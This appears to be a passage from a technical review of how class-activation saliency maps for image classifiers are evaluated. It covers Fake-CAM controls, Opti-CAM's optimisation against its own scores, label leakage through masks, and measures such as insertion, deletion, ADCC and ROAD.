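These results do not support the view that AD only measures brightness. Grad-CAM's poor AD might come from less faithful maps, darker maps, or both, and the results do not show how much darkness contributes. The equal-area test by Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggests that brightness was not the only reason Grad-CAM scored worse than Grad-CAM++, at least in their experiment. When one method's masked images are about twice as bright as another's, it is worth repeating this test before treating the difference in AD as a difference in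 faithfulness. Brightness is less likely to be the main cause of gaps of one or two points, such as those among the other three methods on the ResNets.

### Using Fake-CAM as a control row

Adding Fake-CAM to a results table takes only one extra run of the classifier per image, because *p* is already known. It should be tested with the same images, classes, masking code and fill colour as the real methods. Zhang and colleagues sensibly put it in the first row and exclude it when bolding the best result.

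A useful check before adding the zero is to score a map of all ones without min-max scaling. AD, AI and AG should all be exactly 0. If they are not, the code probably prepares the full and masked images differently, or the classifier gives slightly different results from one run to the next. Either problem would also affect the scores of real saliency methods.

The paper should state the size of the area set to zero. Setting one cell of a 7 by 7 grid to 0 and enlarging the grid by bilinear interpolation gives a black square of 16 by 16 pixels, with a dark fringe that extends for another 32 pixels. This disturbs the image much more than setting one pixel to 0. The difference might explain why Fake-CAM has a higher AD on ResNet-50 in the results of Zhang and colleagues than in those of Poppi and colleagues, but the poster does not give the size of the area.

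Ties are also worth counting. If the code multiplies the raw image by the map and the corner pixel is already black, the map changes nothing and confidence stays the same. A dataset where many images have black borders, such as medical scans, could then give Fake-CAM an AI far below 50. Moving the map's zero to a pixel that is not black would avoid this.

The ViT-B results show how to read such a table. The last column is AG divided by AI.

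| Map | AD | AI | AG | Average gain where confidence rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM (control) | 0.3 | 48.3 | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| Score-CAM | 32.0 | 33.0 | 6.2 | 19% |
| Grad-CAM | 69.4 | 12.4 | 2.5 | 20% |
| XGrad-CAM | 88.1 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 9% |
| Layer-CAM | 82.0 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 7% |

Nearly every real method will have a higher AD than Fake-CAM, because a useful map has to hide part of the image and some loss of confidence is normal. Fake-CAM's AD is therefore not a target for other methods. Its row is a reminder that a map can also get an AD near 0 by hiding almost nothing.

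Each method's AI should be compared with that of the control, Fake-CAM, rather than with 0. None of the real methods in this table raises confidence as often as Fake-CAM's one-pixel change does, so their AI values are not evidence that they remove distracting context. The last column gives the average gain over only the images where confidence rises, which neither AI nor AG measures. For XGrad-CAM and Layer-CAM, this gain is about ten times that of Fake-CAM, but they raise confidence on fewer than one image in 20, so it is weak evidence in favour of either method overall.

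A method's AG should be clearly higher than the control's. If it is not, a low AD suggests that the maps barely change the images, and a high AD suggests that they remove too much.

A published table without a control can be hard to interpret. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) compares seven methods on a vision transformer that classifies photographs of Mexican buildings. Five of the seven have an AI between 0.416 and 0.489, close to what Fake-CAM gets on other networks. The AG values of all seven, from 0.048 to 0.121, are well above the 0.003 and 0.004 that Fake-CAM gets on DeiT-B and ViT-B. This suggests that the maps do more than leave the photographs unchanged. But the network and the images are different, and a Fake-CAM row in the same table would have shown whether they do.

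The same table lists an AD of 0.622 and an AI of 0.486 for the Gradient × Relevance method. The two add up to more than 1, which is impossible. The AD is probably a misplaced decimal point, since 0.062 would be much closer to the other methods' scores. Checking the scores against the limits of the formulas reveals the error, which a control row would not have done.

Fake-CAM controls only for maps that change almost nothing. To test whether a method's score benefits from the brightness or typical position of its maps, one can shuffle the maps so that each photograph gets another photograph's map. The shuffled maps have the same values, sizes and shapes as the originals. If the real maps score only slightly better than the shuffled ones, most of the score comes from something other than the match between map and photograph. A fixed central map, like the box used by Dabkowski and Gal, is a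 simpler control for the tendency of objects to appear in the middle of photographs.

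## Maps optimised to score well

Fake-CAM gets good scores by hiding almost nothing. A method can also get them by searching, on each photograph, for the map that makes the classifier most confident. Zhang and colleagues built Opti-CAM to do this, and its AD, AI and AG are far better than those of any other real method they tested.

### How Opti-CAM builds a map

Like Grad-CAM, Opti-CAM produces a class activation map. Grad-CAM calculates the weights once, from gradients, while Opti-CAM adjusts them repeatedly, using the masked image itself as the guide:

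1. Run the full image through the network and keep the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Give each feature map *k* an adjustable number $u_k$, and use the softmax function to turn these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. Add up the weighted feature maps, enlarge the result to the size of the image and scale it to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply the image by this map, run the network on the product and read off the logit of the class.
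5. Change the numbers $u_k$ slightly in the direction that raises the logit, and return to step 2.

The network's own weights never change. In one line, the method looks for

$$u^*=\arg\max_u\; S_c\Big(x\odot n\big(\mathrm{up}\big(\textstyle\sum_k \mathrm{softmax}(u)_k A^k\big)\big)\Big)$$

where *x* is the image, $S_c$ the class logit, ⊙ pixel-by-pixel multiplication, "up" the enlargement and *n* the scaling.

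Suppose a layer has only two feature maps. One is 1 over a dog and 0 elsewhere, and the other is 1 over a cat and 0 elsewhere. With *u* = (0, 0), both weights are 0.5, and after scaling both animals are fully visible. If the cat lowers the dog's logit, the search raises the first number in *u* relative to the second. At *u* = (2, 0), the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, which scale to brightnesses of 1 and 0.14, so the cat is barely visible.

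Older methods optimise the mask directly, without feature maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Fong and Vedaldi's version as a search for the mask that most reduces the prediction, with penalties on the mask's size and roughness. A later version, extremal perturbation, replaces the size penalty with a fixed area. Opti-CAM has neither penalty. It doesn't need the roughness penalty, because a sum of enlarged feature maps is already smooth, but its objective also doesn't penalise maps that cover most of the picture.

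### One objective for all three scores

A map can affect the three scores only through *o*, and raising *o* never worsens any of them. The drop shrinks until *o* reaches *p*. Above *p*, the image counts toward AI and the gain grows with *o*. A search that maximised *o* on every image would therefore find the best AD, AI and AG available to it, so if it led on all three, that would count as only one success.

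Opti-CAM maximises the logit instead of *o*, and the two can move in opposite directions. For example, if a network has only two classes, dog and cat, and masking raises the dog's logit from 5 to 6 but the cat's from 3 to 5, the dog's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Usually, though, a higher logit should mean a higher probability. Sicre, a co-author of Opti-CAM, acknowledges on a slide with the results that "AD, AG and AI are aligned with our optimization objective".

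The table compares Opti-CAM with the best result that any other real method achieved on each score, from the same set of experiments.

| Network | Opti-CAM, AD | Best other AD | Opti-CAM, AI | Best other AI | Opti-CAM, AG | Best other AG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.5 | 8.6 | 92.8 | 56.7 | 68.8 | 26.6 |
| VGG-16 | 1.3 | 13.5 | 92.7 | 41.7 | 71.2 | 15.6 |
| ViT-B | 0.6 | 28.8 | 90.1 | 33.0 | 18.0 | 6.2 |
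| DeiT-B | 0.9 | 33.5 | 83.5 | 12.5 | 26.0 | 2.2 |

Where Opti-CAM's maps raise the model's confidence, they raise it far more than Fake-CAM's do. The average gain on those images is 74 percent on ResNet-50, compared with 47 percent for Score-CAM and 3.5 percent for Fake-CAM.

Opti-CAM has a different advantage on ViT-B. It raises confidence on many more images than Grad-CAM and Score-CAM do, but its average gain where confidence rises is 20 percent, about the same as theirs.

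The search is slow. Torres Figueroa lists a running time of 16 seconds for Opti-CAM on ViT-B, presumably per image, compared with 0.14 seconds for Grad-CAM, 24 for Score-CAM and 134 for extremal perturbation.

### Sufficient evidence, or a method graded on its own objective?

On a favourable reading, Opti-CAM finds evidence that is sufficient for the prediction. If a network gives "dog" a probability close to 1 when it receives only the masked image, the visible part is enough for that network to predict "dog", which is sometimes useful to know. The search is also limited, because it can only mix feature maps that the network computed from the same photograph. VGG-16 has 512 of these maps in its last convolutional layer, while a mask drawn freely would have 50,176 adjustable pixels.

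On the other reading, the scores mainly show that the optimiser worked. An AG of 68.8 on ResNet-50 shows that maps can score that high. Grad-CAM's maps, with an AG of 17.6, are not necessarily less faithful, because Grad-CAM does not optimise them to raise confidence.

Both readings fit the numbers, but only the first needs evidence beyond them, and it supports a weaker claim than faithfulness. A photograph may contain several sets of pixels that are each enough for the prediction, and the set that raises the logit most need not be the one that produced the original prediction. The second reading is safer for ranking Opti-CAM against methods that don't optimise confidence.

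Extremal perturbation also optimises a mask for the network's output, but the mask has to keep to a fixed area. On ResNet-50 it has an AD of 38.1, an AI of 22.5 and an AG of 9.5. Grad-CAM does better on all three. Opti-CAM and extremal perturbation differ in more than area, but the gap in their scores suggests that Opti-CAM benefits from having no limit on how much of the picture it shows. In a slide deck, Zhang and colleagues themselves describe Opti-CAM's maps as "more spread out".

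On transformers, the maps may be very broad. Torres Figueroa reports that on ViT-B, 28.7 percent of an Opti-CAM map's total value lies inside the annotated box, against 28.6 percent for Fake-CAM. The localisation error is 54.6 percent for Opti-CAM and 54.0 percent for Fake-CAM, whose predicted box is the whole picture. The pattern is the same on DeiT-B. A broad map isn't necessarily unfaithful, because the network may rely on context. But a user would learn little about which parts of the image ViT-B relied on from a map that covers nearly all of it, even if the map's AD is 0.6.

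### Weaker forms of the same search

Score-CAM also optimises for confidence to some degree, because it takes its weights from the network's response to masked images, which is what AD, AI and AG measure. But it is a much weaker search than Opti-CAM, because it tests the feature maps one at a time and never checks the combined map. Given this design, its good results on these scores, here and in the experiments by Poppi and colleagues, are partly to be expected.

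Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, optimised the formula for generating maps instead of the individual map. Their program, SyCAM, combines simple expressions into new rules for weighting feature maps, scores each rule on a chosen metric and keeps the best. In one experiment they ran it for six hours to minimise AD for VGG-16 on the 2,510 Pascal VOC images.

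When the search could use only gradients, it started from Grad-CAM's rule (AD 30.38) and arrived at a simplified Grad-CAM++ (20.49). When it could also use the weights from Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, it found Score-CAM's rule (16.17) and finally the sum of the two sets of weights (15.63). The search optimised only for low AD, and it rediscovered two published methods.

Searching for one rule to use on every photograph leaves far less room to exploit the metric than searching separately on each photograph. The improvement over Score-CAM is only about half a point. The reported scores also appear to come from the same images that guided the search, so a test on new images would be fairer.

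Luque-Cerpa and colleagues say that users can get the kind of map they want by choosing the metric, and that their approach removes human biases from the choice of method. But users still have to use judgement when they choose the metric. If AD rewards something other than faithfulness, a program that minimises AD will optimise for that too.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

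We can test whether an optimised map is faithful only in a case where we know part of the right answer. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau created such a case by training a network that could not use the bottom of the image. They then measured how strongly each method marked that region.

The network resembles VGG-16 without the last pooling layer, so its final feature maps have 14 rows. In the next layer, the weights for the bottom nine rows are fixed at zero. Each cell in the top five rows depends on a large patch of the image, so those rows still respond to much of the picture below them. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, 24 percent of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still classified 66.5 percent of the ImageNet validation images correctly, against 71.5 percent for the same network without the restriction.

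The test images are deliberately difficult. Each contains two animals of the same class, one mostly above the dead zone and one in it. The images come from two datasets of 100 images each. STACK-MIX images join the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another, and STACK-GEN images are generated pictures of one animal stacked on another.

For each map, the researchers took the square root of the sum of squared values in the dead zone and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. The table gives the averages as percentages.

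| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

These figures are easy to misread as shares of the map's area or total value. The dead zone covers 24.1 percent of the map's area, but a map of all ones would score 49.1, the square root of that share. Opti-CAM's 32.7 is well below 49.1 but is still the second worst result in the table. The ten-point gap to Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX is too large to be chance, even with only 100 images.

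The researchers had tuned Opti-CAM's learning rate and number of rounds to get a low AD. Sicre co-wrote both papers, so a careless setup seems unlikely. The experiment is direct evidence that tuning a method for AD does not stop its maps from highlighting regions the network can't use.

Brightness in the dead zone does not change *o*, so the search gets no direct penalty for it. If a feature map responds to both animals and showing the upper one raises the logit, the search gives that feature map more weight, and the lower animal becomes bright in the saliency map as well. The only penalty is indirect, because a very high value in the dead zone makes the rest of the map darker after scaling.

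Other CAM methods make the same mistake for a related reason. They give each feature map one weight for its whole grid, although later layers may use some cells and ignore others. The paper proves this for Grad-CAM on a small network with random weights. With more than 20 filters, the expected value of the map is positive wherever the underlying image patch is not black, including in the half that the network cannot use. HiResCAM avoids the problem by multiplying each cell by its own gradient, which is zero for the unused rows.

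HiResCAM gets a perfect score even though its maps leave out a band, covering 37 percent of the image, that can affect the network's output at least slightly. The maps are zero over the bottom 61 percent of the image, but only 24 percent cannot affect the output. The measure counts only what a map wrongly includes, so a map with a single bright pixel at the top would also score 0.

The study does not report the AD of any method on these images, including the low value reached for Opti-CAM, so we cannot tell from it whether methods with a lower AD generally mark the dead zone more. Score-CAM, which tends to have a low AD elsewhere, marks it less than Grad-CAM does. The results also come from a single modified network, and photographs without a second animal at the bottom might produce smaller errors. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, from 2025, repeats the table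 without adding networks or images.

### When the mask itself supplies the evidence

In the dead zone, a map can be wrong without affecting confidence. A mask's shape can also raise confidence by adding something to the picture that was not in the photograph.

An invented classifier has two classes, "ball" and "cube". The logit for "cube" is always 1. The logit for "ball" starts at 0 and rises by 2 if leather stitching is visible and by 3 if there is a bright disc on a dark ground. A photograph shows a stitched ball in front of a wall of the same brightness, so the stitching is visible but there is no bright disc on a dark ground. The table shows the effect of different masks, each of which keeps part of the photograph and turns the rest black.

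| Image | Stitching visible | Disc on dark ground | Logit for "ball" | Probability of "ball" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | yes | no | 2 | 0.73 | |
| Square mask showing the ball | yes | no | 2 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Round mask showing the ball | yes | yes | 5 | 0.98 | 93% |
| Round mask showing only bare wall | no | yes | 3 | 0.88 | 56% |

The square mask shows what the network used, but its gain is 0. The last mask shows a piece of wall that played no part in the prediction, but it has a drop of 0, counts as an increase and has a gain of 56 percent. A search for the highest logit would choose the round mask placed on the ball. That map happens to mark the right place, but its high AG depends on the disc that the mask created.

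Real networks can also respond to masks in unexpected ways. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, optimised masks to make a network stop recognising an object. For a photograph of a maypole, one mask left the pole in place and introduced sharp, unnatural patterns into the sky. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) uses this example to warn that an optimised mask may reduce a network's performance through artefacts, without identifying the pixels that matter.

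This mask lowered confidence, whereas Opti-CAM raises it. Fong and Vedaldi also did not compute AD, AI or AG, and Opti-CAM's maps are too smooth to form sharp patterns in the sky. The example shows that a search over masks can exploit a network's odd responses, but it does not show how often Opti-CAM does so. Sicre's slides compare optimisation on each image to adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network give a particular output.

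The box study by Zhang and colleagues provides more direct evidence. On VGG-16, Opti-CAM maps with the object's box blacked out scored an AI of 47.1 and an AG of 25.8, compared with 16.3 and 2.8 for the plain background mask. Their AG was also higher than the 15.3 for complete Grad-CAM maps in the same table, even though those maps can show the object.

Both masks hide everything inside the box. The Opti-CAM version differs only in darkening more of the background, and this raises VGG-16's confidence in the class on nearly half the images. The darkening may have removed distracting objects, or the resulting shapes may have resembled something the network associates with the class. The study does not determine which explanation is correct, but it does show that a map can reach a high AG while hiding the labelled object, just by how it shades the surroundings.

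### Masks that carry the label

A mask can also act as a code. Suppose someone explains images of handwritten digits by showing only one pixel of each, the first in the top row for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on. Anyone who knows the code can name the digit from the pixel's position, without seeing any part of the digit.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that some methods learn such codes. These methods jointly train one network to select pixels as the explanation and another to predict the class from those pixels. One such method, L2X, reached 96.0 percent accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with one selected pixel per image. The selector network had classified the digit itself and encoded the class in the pixel's position.

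The researchers exposed the code by training a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with pixels removed at random. EVAL-X was not trained on the selector's choices, so it could not learn to decode them. Its accuracy on L2X's single pixels was 11.4 percent, about the same as guessing. The accuracy of the researchers' own method, REAL-X, fell only from 93.8 to 86.7 percent under the same test.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much class information ordinary saliency masks contain. They trained a classifier on the masks alone, without the photographs' pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier reached almost 80 percent accuracy on one method's masks, compared with 85 percent for a classifier trained on the full images.

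They describe the leak with mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells us about another. For class *C*, mask *M* and masked image *x′*,

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is what the masked image reveals about the class. The first term on the right is what the visible pixels add once the mask is known, and the second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The last term is what the mask would still add for someone who has already seen the masked image.

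In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, with both equally likely, and the test hides the object under black pixels. The mask's position reveals the answer, so the second term is 1 bit. The remaining background adds no information, so the first term is 0. The last term is also 0, because the black area is clearly visible. The total is 1 bit, so a classifier trained on these pictures could answer perfectly even though the object is hidden.

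Neither study shows that AD, AI or AG has this flaw. L2X works because the second network learns the code, and Rong and colleagues' classifier learned to read masks. In an AD test, the classifier finishes training before anyone makes the maps, so a code it never learned, such as one pixel per digit, would not help it.

Because the classifier is fixed, a mask cannot convey the class through an arbitrary code, but an optimiser can still search for masks to which the classifier already responds. A network trained on photographs has learned to recognise many outlines, and Opti-CAM optimises its mask for a specified class. It is an open question whether coarse CAM masks carry much class information in their shape. Rong and colleagues tested scattered pixel masks from gradient methods, and these masks can hold far more detail than a blurred 7 by 7 grid.

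*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of the problem. An explanation encodes the label if it predicts the label better than the values it shows would allow. The paper defines this extra predictive power through conditional dependence. Roughly, the choice of which pixels to show still gives information about the label when the visible values are held fixed. The round mask over the bare wall in the ball example does something similar, because all the evidence comes from the mask's outline, not the wall.

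An unfaithful explanation may pass even when the evaluator cannot learn the code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested EVAL-X on film reviews. The researchers selected the words in each review most strongly associated with the model's predicted label, regardless of how the model had used them. With ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per review, EVAL-X recovered the label with 83.7 percent accuracy, high enough to pass its test for encoding.

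The film reviews may be a closer parallel to AD than the single pixels. Words such as "wonderful" are real evidence for a positive review, so they can support that prediction without a hidden code, but the model may have reached its answer through other words. Similarly, a map that shows the most typical-looking part of a dog could keep a classifier's confidence high even if the classifier's prediction on the full photograph came mainly from the lead and the park. This is an inference from text to images, and none of these studies tested it with AD, AI or AG.

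### Checking an optimised map

Two checks that need little computation can help show how much of a high AG comes from the mask itself. The first is to apply the finished map to a plain grey image and see whether the class probability rises. In the ball example, plain grey gives "ball" a probability of 0.27, and the round mask raises it to 0.88, a rise that comes from the mask alone. With a real network, darkness alone can also shift the probabilities, so the result needs comparing with that of other masks of similar size.

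The second is to optimise the map with one fill colour and score it with another, for example black during the search and the mean colour in the test. Fong and Vedaldi argue that a good explanation should generalise and not depend on a network's artefacts. If Opti-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM mostly disappears when the fill changes, the search has probably adapted its maps to black surroundings. If the advantage remains, such adaptation is less likely, though changing the fill can't reveal brightness in a dead zone.

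## Adding measures that catch what the three scores miss

Changing the fill colour checks for only one suspected problem in one map. Researchers have also proposed general measures to report alongside AD, AI and AG, and several of them give Fake-CAM a bad score. These measures also miss some problems, though mostly different ones from those AD misses.

### Insertion and deletion

Deletion and insertion use the map only to rank the pixels, then change the image in steps. A deletion test runs like this:

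1. Sort the pixels from the highest map value to the lowest.
2. Replace the top 1 percent with a constant colour, run the classifier and record the probability of the class.
3. Continue down the ranking until no original pixels remain.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

Insertion uses the same ranking but adds the pixels to a blank or blurred canvas. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) uses steps of 1 percent, so each test takes about 100 runs of the classifier per image, while AD needs one run beyond the run on the original image.

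Suppose a deletion test removes an image a quarter at a time. With one map, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the area under the curve is 0.24 by the trapezoid rule. With another map, it falls from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, and the area is 0.54. The first map does better because it ranks the pixels that matter at the top.

Petsiuk and colleagues use different fills for the insertion and deletion tests. For insertion, they add pixels to a blurred canvas, because pixels added to a plain one can form a misleading shape. For example, a classifier might mistake an oval region for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges around the new pixels and gives every method a higher insertion score. For deletion, they replace the removed pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can guess what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

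Deletion detects an error that leaves AD unchanged. The network described earlier cannot use the bottom 24 percent of the image, so if a map ranks that strip above everything else, the deletion curve stays flat while the strip is removed. With a starting confidence of 0.9, this flat stretch alone adds 0.24 × 0.9, or 0.22, to the area under the curve. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues report a total deletion score of 0.147 for Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet-50.

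#### Fake-CAM and the order of tied pixels

Poppi and colleagues ran both tests on Fake-CAM. The table gives the areas in percent.

| Network | Fake-CAM, deletion (lower is better) | Grad-CAM, deletion | Fake-CAM, insertion (higher is better) | Grad-CAM, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 32.87 | 11.12 | 35.70 | 19.56 |
| ResNet-18 | 31.12 | 13.43 | 33.44 | 41.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 38.06 | 17.49 | 38.72 | 48.48 |
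| ResNet-101 | 43.66 | 18.66 | 41.64 | 47.47 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 41.67 | 20.73 | 43.31 | 50.30 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 48.90 | 20.47 | 46.79 | 61.04 |

Deletion exposes Fake-CAM on all six networks. Insertion exposes it on five, but on VGG-16 Fake-CAM beats Grad-CAM by 16 points and also beats XGrad-CAM (14.95) and Smooth Grad-CAM++ (31.36).

Fake-CAM's insertion and deletion scores differ by less than 3 points on each network. All but one of its pixels have the same value, so the sorting routine decides their order. If both tests use the same fill, adding pixels in an arbitrary order gives roughly the same curve as removing them in an arbitrary order. The insertion score minus the deletion score should therefore be near zero for an uninformative ranking. Dekdegue and colleagues report this difference as an overall score. Applied to the results of Poppi and colleagues, it ranks Fake-CAM last on all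 six networks, though only narrowly on VGG-16 (2.83 against 3.36 for XGrad-CAM).

An uninformative map no longer scores zero if insertion starts from a blurred canvas and deletion ends in a flat colour. Zhang and colleagues report a difference between the two scores of 22.6 for Fake-CAM on ResNet-50, compared with 51.6 for Grad-CAM. A reader who expected an uninformative map to score zero would greatly overrate a method that scored 25, so these tests need a control row too.

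#### Why Opti-CAM loses its lead

On ResNet-50, Opti-CAM has the worst insertion and deletion scores of the seven real methods that Zhang and colleagues tested. It scores 62.0 on insertion, against 66.3 for Grad-CAM, and 19.7 on deletion, against 14.7. On VGG-16, Opti-CAM does worse than Grad-CAM on insertion (59.2 against 64.1) but slightly better on deletion (11.0 against 11.6).

Their reply is that insertion and deletion favour small, compact maps. There is some independent evidence that the fineness of a map affects the scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) compares several grid sizes for one method, using MobileNetV2 and 1,000 ImageNet images. Coarser maps did better on insertion and finer ones on deletion. For example, one grid scored 0.402 on insertion and 0.097 on deletion, while a finer grid scored 0.340 and 0.090. The paper recommends deletion because its early steps stay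 close to a real photograph, whereas insertion starts from an image far from any real photograph.

Still, neither test directly penalises broad maps, because both use only the ranking of the pixels, and a broad map can rank them as well as a narrow one. Opti-CAM's search evaluates the masked image as a whole, which does little to put the bright pixels in the right order. That could explain the result even if the tests are unbiased. Either way, the method's large lead on AD, AI and AG does not carry over to a test it didn't optimise.

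Other methods also rank differently depending on the measure. On ResNet-50, extremal perturbation has the highest insertion score (70.7) but the worst AD of the real methods (38.1). On VGG-16, Layer-CAM has the best deletion score (6.4) but the worst AD of the real methods (48.9). A team that replaced AD with one of these tests could recommend a method it would have rejected under AD.

The measures disagree partly because AD depends on the map's values, while insertion and deletion depend only on their order. A good map therefore keeps its insertion and deletion scores even if it is squeezed into the range from 0.99 to 1 or made much too dark.

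### Coherency, complexity and ADCC

Poppi and colleagues responded to Fake-CAM with two measures that do look at the values, and combined them with AD.

Coherency tests whether a method gives the same answer twice. Compute the map, mask the image with it, and run the method again on the masked image. If *r* is the Pearson correlation between the two maps, then

$$\text{Coherency}=\frac{1+r}{2}$$

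usually as a percentage. The rescaling makes the numbers look generous, since a second map unrelated to the first gets 50 percent. Grad-CAM's coherency of 69.20 on VGG-16 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.38, and Score-CAM's 93.83 to one of 0.88. Domeniconi and colleagues print the formula without the rescaling, so values from the two papers are not interchangeable.

A low coherency may mean either that the method depended on context the mask removed or that the network handled the darkened image poorly, a familiar problem with masked images. A map that ignores its input gets a perfect score, so Fake-CAM has a coherency of 100 on every network.

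Complexity is the average value of the map. The paper defines it as a sum of absolute values, but the published percentages only make sense if that sum is divided by the number of pixels. Lower is better, so a map of all zeros gets the best possible score.

ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three parts, each arranged so that 1 is best:

$$\mathrm{ADCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\mathrm{AD}}}$$

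Here AD and complexity are fractions. A harmonic mean is low if any one part is close to zero. For Fake-CAM, coherency and 1 − AD are both about 1, but only one of the map's 50,176 pixels is black, so 1 − complexity is 1/50,176. The formula gives 3/50,178, or 0.006 percent, which rounds to the 0.01 that Poppi and colleagues report for all six networks.

#### How much weight darkness gets

ADCC therefore catches Fake-CAM, but its ranking of real methods depends heavily on complexity. On ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM has the best ADCC (76.09) although its AD of 28.06 is almost four times Score-CAM's 7.20. Grad-CAM's maps have an average value of 25.57 percent, against 46.86 percent for Score-CAM's, and this lower complexity outweighs the larger drop in confidence.

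Whether this is an improvement depends on the network. If a classifier recognises "seashore" from the whole width of a photograph, a faithful map has to be broad, which lowers its ADCC score. Complexity reflects a reasonable preference for short explanations, but a map can satisfy that preference without being faithful.

Poppi and colleagues define ADCC for one image, but their published values match the formula applied to the dataset averages, to within a tenth of a point. The two procedures can give quite different results. For two images with perfect coherency, almost no complexity, and drops of 0 and 99 percent, scoring each image first gives 1 and 0.03, with a mean of 0.51. Averaging the drops first gives 0.75, so a method that fails badly on a few images scores much higher this way.

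### A map at half brightness

Domeniconi and colleagues found a control map that defeats ADCC. It is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel set to 0 and another set to 1. These two pixels keep min-max scaling from changing the map and give it the variation that a correlation needs. The masked image is the photograph at half brightness.

The map is the same for every input, so its coherency is 1. Its complexity is 0.5. Classifiers often recognise a photograph that is too dark, so the drop may be small. If AD is 0.1,

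$$\mathrm{ADCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{1}+\dfrac{1}{0.5}+\dfrac{1}{0.9}}=0.73$$

That is a respectable score. On ResNeXt-50, Poppi and colleagues report 73.16 for Grad-CAM++ and 73.58 for Smooth Grad-CAM++. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on six convolutional networks, with group averages from 0.70 to 0.81.

A uniform map at half brightness cannot score above 0.75 on ADCC, even if confidence never falls. A darker one might. With a brightness of 0.3 and an AD of 0.2, its ADCC would be 0.82, equal to the best result in Poppi and colleagues' table. The AD here is a guess, and Domeniconi and colleagues tested only a brightness of 0.5, but the actual AD is easy to measure for a given network.

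Their test on 1,000 ImageNet images included the half-brightness map, Fake-CAM, and a random map that draws each pixel's value uniformly between 0 and 1. The half-brightness map's AD and ADCC values were comparable with those of real methods.

The random map has the same average value, about 0.5, but masking with it covers the photograph in grain, which disturbs a classifier in a way that uniform darkening does not. Its coherency depends on whether the program draws a new map for the masked image, in which case the two maps are unrelated and *r* is about 0, or reuses the first one, which makes *r* equal to 1.

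AG has not been tested with this control. Fake-CAM gets a low AG because it barely changes the image, but halving the brightness changes it a great deal. This could raise confidence noticeably on some photographs, for instance where a bright competing object fades, so the half-brightness map may well have a higher AG than Fake-CAM.

### ROAD and ARCC

ROAD (Remove and Debias) goes back to ranking pixels. Rong and colleagues had shown that the shape of a mask can reveal the class, so they designed ROAD to hide that shape. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise, so the gap blends into the picture.

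A plain fill colour leaves the mask visible, so anything its shape reveals about the class affects the result. A blended fill makes the mask hard to reconstruct. In Rong and colleagues' decomposition of the class information, this increases what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled image, until that amount roughly cancels what the mask reveals on its own, leaving the information in the visible pixels. They report that this fill also let them skip retraining the classifier on altered images, which an older test called ROAR requires, and cut computation by up to 99 percent.

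The test runs in two directions, removing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. Domeniconi and colleagues turn the two into one number. They remove 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the pixels, and at each level subtract the class probability after removing the most relevant pixels from the probability after removing the least relevant. ROAD is the mean of the four differences. For example:

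| Share removed | Least relevant removed | Most relevant removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| **ROAD** | | | **0.50** |

This takes eight extra runs of the classifier, far fewer than insertion and deletion at 1 percent steps. Uniform maps fail because nearly all their pixels tie, which makes the choice of "most relevant" and "least relevant" pixels arbitrary. There is then no reason to expect removing one set to hurt the network more than removing the other. In the test on 1,000 images, ROAD was low for all three control maps and high for the real methods.

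#### From ROAD to ARCC

Because ROAD uses only the ranking, it ignores contrast. It stays at 0.71 when Domeniconi and colleagues brighten their Grad-CAM++ map with a power of 1/8. To make the measure respond to the values, they put ROAD in the place of 1 − AD in the ADCC formula and call the result ARCC:

$$\mathrm{ARCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}}}$$

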